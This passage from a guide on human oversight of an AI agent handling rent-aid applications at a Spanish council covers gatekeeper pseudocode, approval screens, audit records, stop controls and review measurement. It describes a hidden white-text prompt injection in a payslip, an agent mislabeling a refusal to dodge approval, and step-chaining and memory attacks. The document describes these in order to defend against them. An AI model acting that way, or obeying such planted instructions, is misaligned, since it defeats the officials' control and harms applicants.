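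The ratings also make little difference to what a person does. For uses ranging from summaries of personal files up to priority alerts, the annex prescribes editorial review, human control if the use involves decisions, and no binding content. A unit could decide that a summary does not involve a decision and give it only an editorial review, in which the reviewer checks the prose but may not compare it with the file. The general policy's requirement of prior validation is the better rule, and a council that copies the annex should include it too.

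These are plans, and the AEPD describes its list of uses as illustrative. A language model would prepare material and a person would act on it. The automation that Spanish authorities have formally approved in recent years, such as the ships' electronic crew lists in a resolution the BOE published in August 2025, lets a program act alone on a narrow task. An agent that reads Ana's payslip and then writes to her combines the two approaches, so neither example is a precedent her council can copy.

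### A system in which the official works and the AI assists

British planning offices have tried dividing document processing between software and officers. Councils there must publish the documents in planning applications, but data protection law requires them to remove personal details first, and officers spend a lot of time blacking out telephone numbers. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a system that suggests what to remove, fills in fields such as a document's title and date, and marks features on drawings. It does not save or remove anything until an officer confirms.

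They call this "AI in the loop". They use "human in the loop" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a system where the AI does the work and passes exceptions to a person. The distinction is useful for Ana's council because an agent that sends officials only the difficult cases also decides which cases are difficult.

A pilot began in autumn 2025 at four authorities that each handle between 2,000 and 6,000 applications a year. The published figures come from an earlier controlled test on 440 documents, in which the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35 and users accepted 92 per cent of the suggestions. The system found 97 per cent of names and 92 per cent of signatures.

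Those detection rates are good, but an officer who only confirms the system's suggestions will not find the signatures it missed. In documents with 1,000 signatures, the system would suggest about 920 and miss about 80. To find the rest, the officer would have to look at the pages herself, which takes some of the time that the system saves. The 92 per cent acceptance rate does not reflect these omissions because it covers only the suggestions that the system made.

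The way the work is divided when checking a site plan would also suit rent aid. The model looks for a north arrow and a scale, a simple fixed rule tests whether the arrow is there and the scale is one the authority accepts, and the officer confirms or overrides the result. In Ana's case, a model could find the pay figure and show where it appears on the payslip, an ordinary program could compare the annual total with 15,000 euros, and the official could concentrate on whether September was a typical month. Checking register queries this carefully would be wasteful, because an official who had to confirm each of 1,000 look-ups would have less time for the payslips.

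## Building approval, permissions and records into an agent system

An agent at Ana's council should be able to prepare a refusal but not issue one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an instruction to the model makes a forbidden step less likely but does not prevent it. The council therefore has to build the limits into ordinary software around the model.

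| Component | What it does | Main duty it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | Gives the agent its own identity and a short list of permissions | ENS rules on identification and access |
| Gatekeeper | Checks each act before a tool runs and holds those that need approval | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Approval screen | Shows an official the evidence and takes her answer | Meaningful human involvement; later, human oversight under the AI Act |
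| Approval record | Preserves what she saw and decided | Accountability under the GDPR |
| Signing service | Lets the competent body sign the approved text | Articles 42 and 43 of Law 40/2015 |
| Stop control | Halts the agent and returns open files to staff | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, once they apply |

No law prescribes this arrangement. A village could omit most of it if an official copies the agent's text into the usual case system by hand.

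### An account that can propose but not sign

The agent works under its own account, as the ENS requires, with as few permissions as the task allows. The council could give it a tool that accepts only Ana's identity number, fixes the tax year and returns one figure, rather than access to the whole tax database. In the case system, the agent can write only to a folder of proposals.

Spain's regional audit offices will check some of this. The *Guía de auditoría de determinados procesos automatizados* (2025), published by their association, ASOCEX, covers fixed-rule automation. Under the guide, auditors check that each software robot has its own named account, minimum privileges and a regularly changed password. They also test whether the authority can withdraw a robot's access.

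The agent does not hold a signing key, the secret data that produces an electronic signature or seal. If it held the key to the council's seal, it could misread a payslip and issue a refusal that looks valid. Withholding the key also prevents an attacker who takes control of the agent from using it to sign decisions. A separate program sends the notifications and accepts only texts that the competent body has signed.

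The data protection agency (AEPD) supports this separation in its non-binding guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), which includes a rule of thumb from browser security called the Rule of 2. An agent without human supervision may do at most two of three things: process unchecked material, access sensitive information, and act automatically. Ana's payslip comes from outside and her tax record is sensitive, so an agent that reads both should not act without human supervision.

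Strictly applied, the rule would forbid even an automatic letter asking Ana for a missing lease. The AEPD also lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may call for approval. The council can keep such letters automatic by having an ordinary program, rather than the agent, decide whether to send them. When the agent reports "lease missing", the program confirms that the bylaw requires a lease and that the registry holds none, then fills in a fixed letter and sends it to the address on file. A manipulated agent could at worst trigger an unnecessary reminder.

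The agent's memory needs limits too, because the AEPD counts writing to long-term memory as an action. If the agent remembers earlier files, a hidden instruction in one applicant's payslip could affect the next applicant's case. The council loses little by starting each file with an empty memory, since everything relevant to Ana should be in her file.

### The rule outside the model

The gatekeeper is a small program between the agent and its tools, and the model cannot edit it. The program reads only the type of act and the approval record, so the model's explanations have no effect on it.

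```
ALONE    = {search_register, save_proposal, request_listed_document}
APPROVAL = {unusual_request, close_file, refuse, award}

before any tool runs:
    type = type of the tool          # not the agent's description of it
    if the stop control is on:       block
    if type is in ALONE:             run the tool, write the log, end
    if type is not in APPROVAL:      block and alert the supervisor
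    if a hearing is due and unfinished, and type is refuse or award:
                                     block
    look for an approval of this exact text in this case
    if there is none, or the official lacked authority,
       or new documents have arrived since:
                                     hold the act in the approval queue
    otherwise:                       pass the text on, write the log
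                                     # decisions go to the competent body
```

The tool sets the type because an agent might label a refusal as an information letter. For the same reason, the agent has no tool for sending free text. A friendly email telling Ana that she earns too much would discourage her almost as much as a refusal, and it would bypass the approval step.

The program identifies the exact text by calculating a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character. An approval given on Monday therefore doesn't cover a version the agent rewords on Tuesday. The check for new documents protects Ana if her employer's letter arrives after the official has approved the refusal.

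The line about the hearing follows the AEPD's suggestion that administrators fix the main steps of a process in code and leave only the detail of each step to the agent. A public body can easily do this because Law 39/2015 already sets the steps.

Kaptein and colleagues would consider this program too simple, because it mainly checks one act at a time. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but in sequence they can leak data. For example, the agent might open a neighbour's file and copy her salary into a letter to Ana. They propose a policy engine outside the agents that evaluates each step in light of all previous steps, across every agent in the organisation.

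That is a good idea for a ministry whose agents pass work to one another. However, the argument for it is conceptual, with no experiments to support it, and two of the three researchers list a company, Kyvvu, as an affiliation. A council with one agent can get much of the benefit by limiting each session to one file, so the agent has no access to the neighbour's salary and cannot copy it.

### What the official sees

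The official needs the source documents next to the proposal, with a link from each figure to the page it came from. An ordinary program adds warnings, for example when the tax record and the payslip fall on opposite sides of the 15,000-euro ceiling, or the proposal leaves out a document on the registry's list.

Omissions deserve a prominent warning. ASOCEX's *Guía de auditoría de procesos de gestión que integran Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2026), the newer of the two audit guides, cites a May 2026 report by the auditor general of Ontario on 20 suppliers of software that turns medical consultations into notes. Software from 17 suppliers left out relevant information, software from 12 recorded different drugs from the ones the doctor had prescribed, and software from nine invented treatments or ordered blood tests the doctor had not requested. These figures suggest that omissions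 are the most common fault, although they count suppliers rather than errors per note, and a conversation is harder to summarise than a payslip.

When the evidence conflicts, the screen should hide the system's proposed decision until the official has recorded her own view. Experiments on reviewers modestly support this, but it takes extra time, so it makes little sense when an applicant has 9,000 euros and nothing contradicts that figure. Whether the screen hides a proposal must depend on the evidence, because if it hid only proposed refusals, officials would soon learn that a hidden proposal meant "refuse".

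Accepting and rejecting should take the same effort, so neither button is preselected and both require a one-line reason. Equalizing the work that follows is harder, because an official who accepts receives a finished decision while one who rejects may have to write her own. The system should therefore use her finding to draft the opposite decision. Asking Ana for more evidence should be just as quick, or officials will tend to settle doubtful files with whichever answer is easiest.

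The AEPD also suggests hiding some personal details from the person who decides, to reduce bias. The council could cover Ana's name and place of birth while the official assesses her social need, but somebody would first have to confirm that the payslip belongs to her and not to another person with the same surname.

### What the record holds

The approval record should let a stranger reconstruct the official's decision a year later. Suppose the agent proposed refusing Ana and the official disagreed:

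| Field | Entry in Ana's case | What somebody can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and act | File 318, proposed refusal | Which act the answer covers |
| Agent | Account "rent-aid-1"; head of housing | Who is responsible for the agent |
| Versions | Model of 3 November, instructions 17, income rule 3 | Which other files a faulty version affected |
| Material used | 13 of 14 registry documents; tax query at 10:01 | What the agent left out |
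| Official | Name, post and authority to act | Whether she could change the outcome |
| First view | "Extra pay was temporary, income below ceiling", 11:20 | What she thought before seeing the proposal |
| What she saw | Proposal as displayed at 11:21, one warning, documents opened | Whether she had the relevant evidence |
| Answer | Rejected, 11:26 | What she did with the proposal |
| Reason | "Employer's letter, document 11" | Whether the evidence supports her |
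| Final text | Fingerprint of the new draft | Whether the competent body signed that text |

The version fields are easy to forget, but they help the council trace errors later. If it discovers in March that version 17 of the instructions made the model treat holiday bonuses as regular income, it can find every affected applicant in minutes. Without those fields, staff would have to reopen every file, which they probably wouldn't do.

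The AEPD recommends recording enough settings to repeat a decision, including those that control the randomness in a model's answers. This may not work with a model that runs on a supplier's computers, since the supplier can change more than those settings. The council should therefore preserve the proposal exactly as the official saw it, whether or not the model would produce it again.

These records need to satisfy both auditors and data protection officers. ASOCEX asks whether the authority keeps the instructions, answers, sources, versions, users and actions. The AEPD worries about personal data accumulating in logs, and advises that a model shared between several tasks should store almost none of the content. Its solution meets both needs by having the council keep the content in its record for rent aid, while the supplier's model stores only minimal technical data.

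The record also contains data about the caseworker. The council could use the times at which she opened documents to monitor her pace, although opening a document doesn't prove that she read it. The AEPD lists profiling of an agent's users as a threat. A fair compromise would be to give managers team figures and open an individual's entries only for an audit, an appeal or a specific concern.

### When something fails

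Suppose a payslip contains a hidden instruction, written in white on a white background, for the agent to report a lower income. The AEPD describes attacks of this kind, including versions that take effect only at a later stage, such as when the agent writes the summary. The gatekeeper would prevent an automatic award, but a false proposal could still reach the official.

The council can reduce the risk by having a separate model read the payslip. That model has no tools and may return only fixed fields, such as the month, the employer and the gross pay, so the main agent never receives the hidden sentence. The attack might still change the pay figure, so the official needs to see the original payslip beside it. But she cannot see white text, so an ordinary program should compare the text stored in the document with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. A flag does not prove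 fraud, because payroll software could leave invisible text behind by accident, and the council must still decide the application.

A register that is down causes an error that is harder to notice. The AEPD describes an agent that sends a badly written query, receives incomplete data, treats them as complete and bases further steps on them. The tax tool should therefore return different answers for "no record" and "no reply". After "no reply", the file waits while the program tries again, and an official takes over if the deadline is close. The agent must not refuse Ana, or ask her for the tax record, just because the council's connection failed.

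Model updates need testing before they go live. The AEPD recommends controlling when updates take effect, keeping a way to return to the previous version, and running "golden tests", which compare a system's results with answers known to be correct. The council could keep 200 old cases for these tests, with the applicants' identities removed, and run each one several times because a model may answer differently each time.

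When the model is updated, the council has to compare the old and new results case by case, because two versions with the same number of errors can fail different applicants. If both get six of the 200 cases wrong, the old errors might be scattered while the new ones all concern people with two employers. The council also has to decide beforehand which groups of applicants the test set must include. Proposals from the old version that are still in the queue can stay there, since the record shows which version produced them.

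Sometimes the only safe response to a fault is to stop the agent. The AEPD recommends a fixed limit on the number of steps an agent can take, and circuit breakers that halt it automatically if it repeats the same steps endlessly or opens large numbers of records. Caseworkers also need a stop control, since they may be the first to notice several strange proposals in a row. Stopping the agent should disable its account, hold any unsent letters and list the open files by deadline, with the stage each has reached, so that staff can continue from that list in the ordinary case system.

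A return to manual work requires people who can still do it. If an official needs 30 minutes to handle a file without the agent and 12 with it, the same caseload takes two and a half times as many hours when the agent is stopped. A stop control is of little use if the head of housing is afraid to use it because the office could not handle the extra work. The council should therefore decide in advance which work can wait and where the extra staff will come from, and practise the changeover once a year.

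### The approval queue

Suppose the agent in a large city produces 600 proposals a week and an official needs 12 minutes for each. That is 120 hours of work a week, enough to occupy about 3.4 officials full time on 35-hour weeks. If holidays, training and meetings take a fifth of their time, each has 28 hours left and the city needs about 4.3 officials.

With only three officials working the full 35 hours, the city can review 525 proposals a week. The queue grows by 75 a week, so after ten weeks 750 people are waiting. The system must never treat a proposal as approved because nobody answered it in time. It should warn the manager early, for example when the queue exceeds what staff can clear in five days. Slowing the agent down would make the queue look shorter without helping the applicants, because their deadlines would keep running.

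Kaptein and colleagues consider human approval useful but warn against relying on it as the only control. A fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review, and a reviewer given long texts and little time may approve requests without properly checking them. Approval may also come after the agent has already opened data it should not have seen. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval point through a series of steps that each look innocent. They conclude that other rules should determine when to call on a person and what to show her.

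This is convincing for the small steps inside a case, such as searching a register. It is less useful for the decision itself, because the law often already specifies when a person must take part. A city cannot stop reviewing refusals just because there are too many. If it cannot staff the reviews, it has to process fewer cases with the agent, make each review quicker without reducing it to a formality, or obtain a legal basis for automating some decisions.

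Because files differ, the city may be able to reduce the 12-minute average. For example, 450 of the 600 files might be simple and take six minutes each, while the other 150 contain conflicting evidence and take 30 minutes each. The total is still 120 hours, but knowing this split lets the city assign experienced staff to the 150 and improve the screen for the 450. If better links to the source documents cut a simple review to four minutes, the total falls to 105 hours, exactly the workload of three officials.

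Sampling saves more time. If officials reviewed all the difficult files but only one in ten of the simple ones, the review would take 79.5 hours, or about 2.3 officials. The other 405 applicants would receive decisions that no official had considered. Where those applicants are individuals, Article 22 of the GDPR forbids this without a valid exception. Officials should also review every discretionary supplement, not just a sample.

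The city can lawfully use sampling to check routine register searches, or automated awards made under a bylaw that meets the GDPR's conditions. Companies' applications fall outside Article 22, so the city may be able to use sampling for those too, subject to Spanish and regional law. The city can also use sampling as a second check in addition to individual review, which raises no difficulty under the GDPR.

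A second check is worthwhile because files can be wrongly sorted into simple and difficult. If the sorting wrongly labels nine of the 450 files as simple each week, a weekly random sample of 45 would contain 0.9 of them on average, and none in nearly two weeks out of five. Over four weeks, the chance of missing all of them falls to about 2 per cent, so the sample can reveal a persistent fault but will not catch every wrongly sorted file. The sorting should use fixed rules, such as whether two income figures disagree, rather than the agent's confidence in its own answer.

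### Oversight after the launch

Somebody has to check the queue, the tests and the alerts every week, and public bodies may not have a position for that work. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on a review of earlier research and on semi-structured interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. All six had taken a certificate course on AI that Schmitz coordinated.

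The interviewees said that project teams consult the data protection or security unit when they start a project, use a new kind of data or add a feature, but that oversight generally does not continue as a regular process once the unit has approved the project. Some teams reduced the scope of their projects before approaching these units, which can veto projects. Staff outside the digital departments often saw checking a new tool as one more burden. Interviewees reported better results where steering teams of experts from different departments made oversight part of project management, or where AI specialists from many units formed informal networks.

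Schmitz and colleagues relied on a narrow sample of six people who chose to take the same course and who described the oversight of digital projects in general. Their conclusions about agents are therefore partly inference. The inference is plausible because an agent can change its behaviour without any event that would prompt a new approval. Schmitz and colleagues recommend moving daily oversight towards the departments that use the agent, with some central coordination.

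In the council, the housing department would review the alerts and rejected proposals each week, while the IT department would monitor the technical logs. Schmitz and colleagues advise building tools that the two groups can use separately, and designing the screens with the officials who will use them. A caseworker can act on "payslip missing from summary" far more easily than on a model's error code. Schmitz and colleagues also recommend keeping a human fallback for old systems that automated tools cannot monitor, and a small council probably has several of these.

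The AEPD warns that when an agent causes harm, organisations may be tempted to blame the supervising official for faults in the system's design. It wants the official's responsibility to be clear but limited, and says that it cannot replace the controller's own diligence. The agency also asks for regular audits of whether human supervision works, which would show whether the council gave the official an impossible job.

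### What the auditors will ask for

External auditors may be the first to test these controls. The presidents of the regional audit offices approved the guide on fixed-rule automation in December 2025 and the one on generative AI on 1 July 2026. The second guide lists approval by the national Court of Auditors as pending. Both guides are working instructions for auditors and create no new duties for councils, but councils can use them to prepare for auditors' questions.

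For fixed-rule automation, auditors check whether the authority has designated the bodies that Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires, uses a valid signature method and keeps unalterable records from which each decision can be reconstructed. They ask for the technical specifications, test plans, contingency plan and activity logs. ASOCEX also states that automated administrative action cannot involve value judgements. Scholars dispute this reading of Article 41, but a council that automates the social-need supplement should expect criticism from auditors as well as judges.

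A Covid grant scheme for hotels in Andalusia shows why the records matter. The region hired a firm under an emergency contract to build a software robot that ran up to 40 checks on each application. By the time the region's auditors arrived, the robot was no longer in use and the original evidence of all its checks was not available, so they worked from a later file containing copies of some of the checks. Staff had checked some documents by hand because the robot could not read them, but the case system could not show whether the robot or a person had carried out a check. The auditors also examined cases in which the robot had found an unmet requirement and the region had awarded the grant anyway.

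An approval record would have answered most of the auditors' questions about the Andalusian robot, if the region had kept it after retiring the robot. The robot followed fixed rules, so the auditors could at least work out what it should have done, which would have been harder with a language model.

For generative AI, ASOCEX tells auditors to assume that a tool is opaque unless the authority proves otherwise, and not to rely on its output without other evidence. The documents and facts they may request include:

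- an inventory of AI uses, with the person responsible for each, and of tools that staff may not use;
- a definition of which decisions require human intervention, with the names and training of the people who provide it;
- a written review procedure, the log of human supervision and a record of disagreements with the system;
- minimum standards for accuracy and for the amount of human correction, with test results against known answers;
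- a procedure for suspending the system, including an emergency stop;
- the supplier's contract, with terms on notice of model changes, audit rights and what happens to the data at the end.

They will also ask whether the person who writes the agent's main instructions can approve changes to them. It may be hard to separate the two roles in a department of four people, but an official from another department could approve the changes instead. The guide's annex still gives August 2026 as the main date for the AI Act, subject to a possible postponement. That postponement has since happened, so a council may have to point an auditor to the new dates.

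In central government, Article 142 of the General Budgetary Law, which ASOCEX quotes, requires the state comptroller to audit an automated procedure subject to its control before the authority approves the procedure's rules. If a later audit finds serious defects, the comptroller can suspend the application, immediately if necessary. The regions have similar laws. Ana's council could ask its own auditor for the same kind of review before launch, when the design is easier to change.

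### Measuring the review

Four measurements would tell the council whether its approval step works, although each has a blind spot.

| Measurement | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Put old, disguised cases with wrong proposals in the queue | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Override rate | Count changed and rejected proposals, by type of case | Whether the changes were right |
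| Time per case | Compare the spread of times with the length of the files | Whether the official was thinking |
| Reversals on appeal | Link each successful appeal to its approval record | People who never appeal |

The planted cases need invented identities, and the gatekeeper must block them from the signing service so that no citizen receives a false decision. The cases should include omissions as well as wrong figures. Officials should learn the result straight after answering, so that each test also trains them.

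Suppose the large city plants 120 errors in a year and its officials catch 84, or 70 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true catch rate is probably between 61 and 78 per cent. If 5 per cent of the 600 weekly proposals are wrong, officials see 30 errors a week and miss about nine, which leads to roughly 470 wrong decisions a year. The estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which the city cannot know for certain.

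Appeals will reveal only some of the 470, especially since nobody appeals against aid they should not have received. The city could partly make up for this by having a second official re-decide a random sample of 50 refusals and 50 awards each quarter, without seeing the first result. At 12 minutes per case, this would take 20 hours a quarter.

The city should decide how it will respond to poor results before it sees the figures, because by then it will have paid for the system and reorganised the office around it. For example, if officials miss more than half of the planted omissions two months in a row, the city could withdraw the agent's summaries and have staff work from the documents again, while the agent continues to search the registers.
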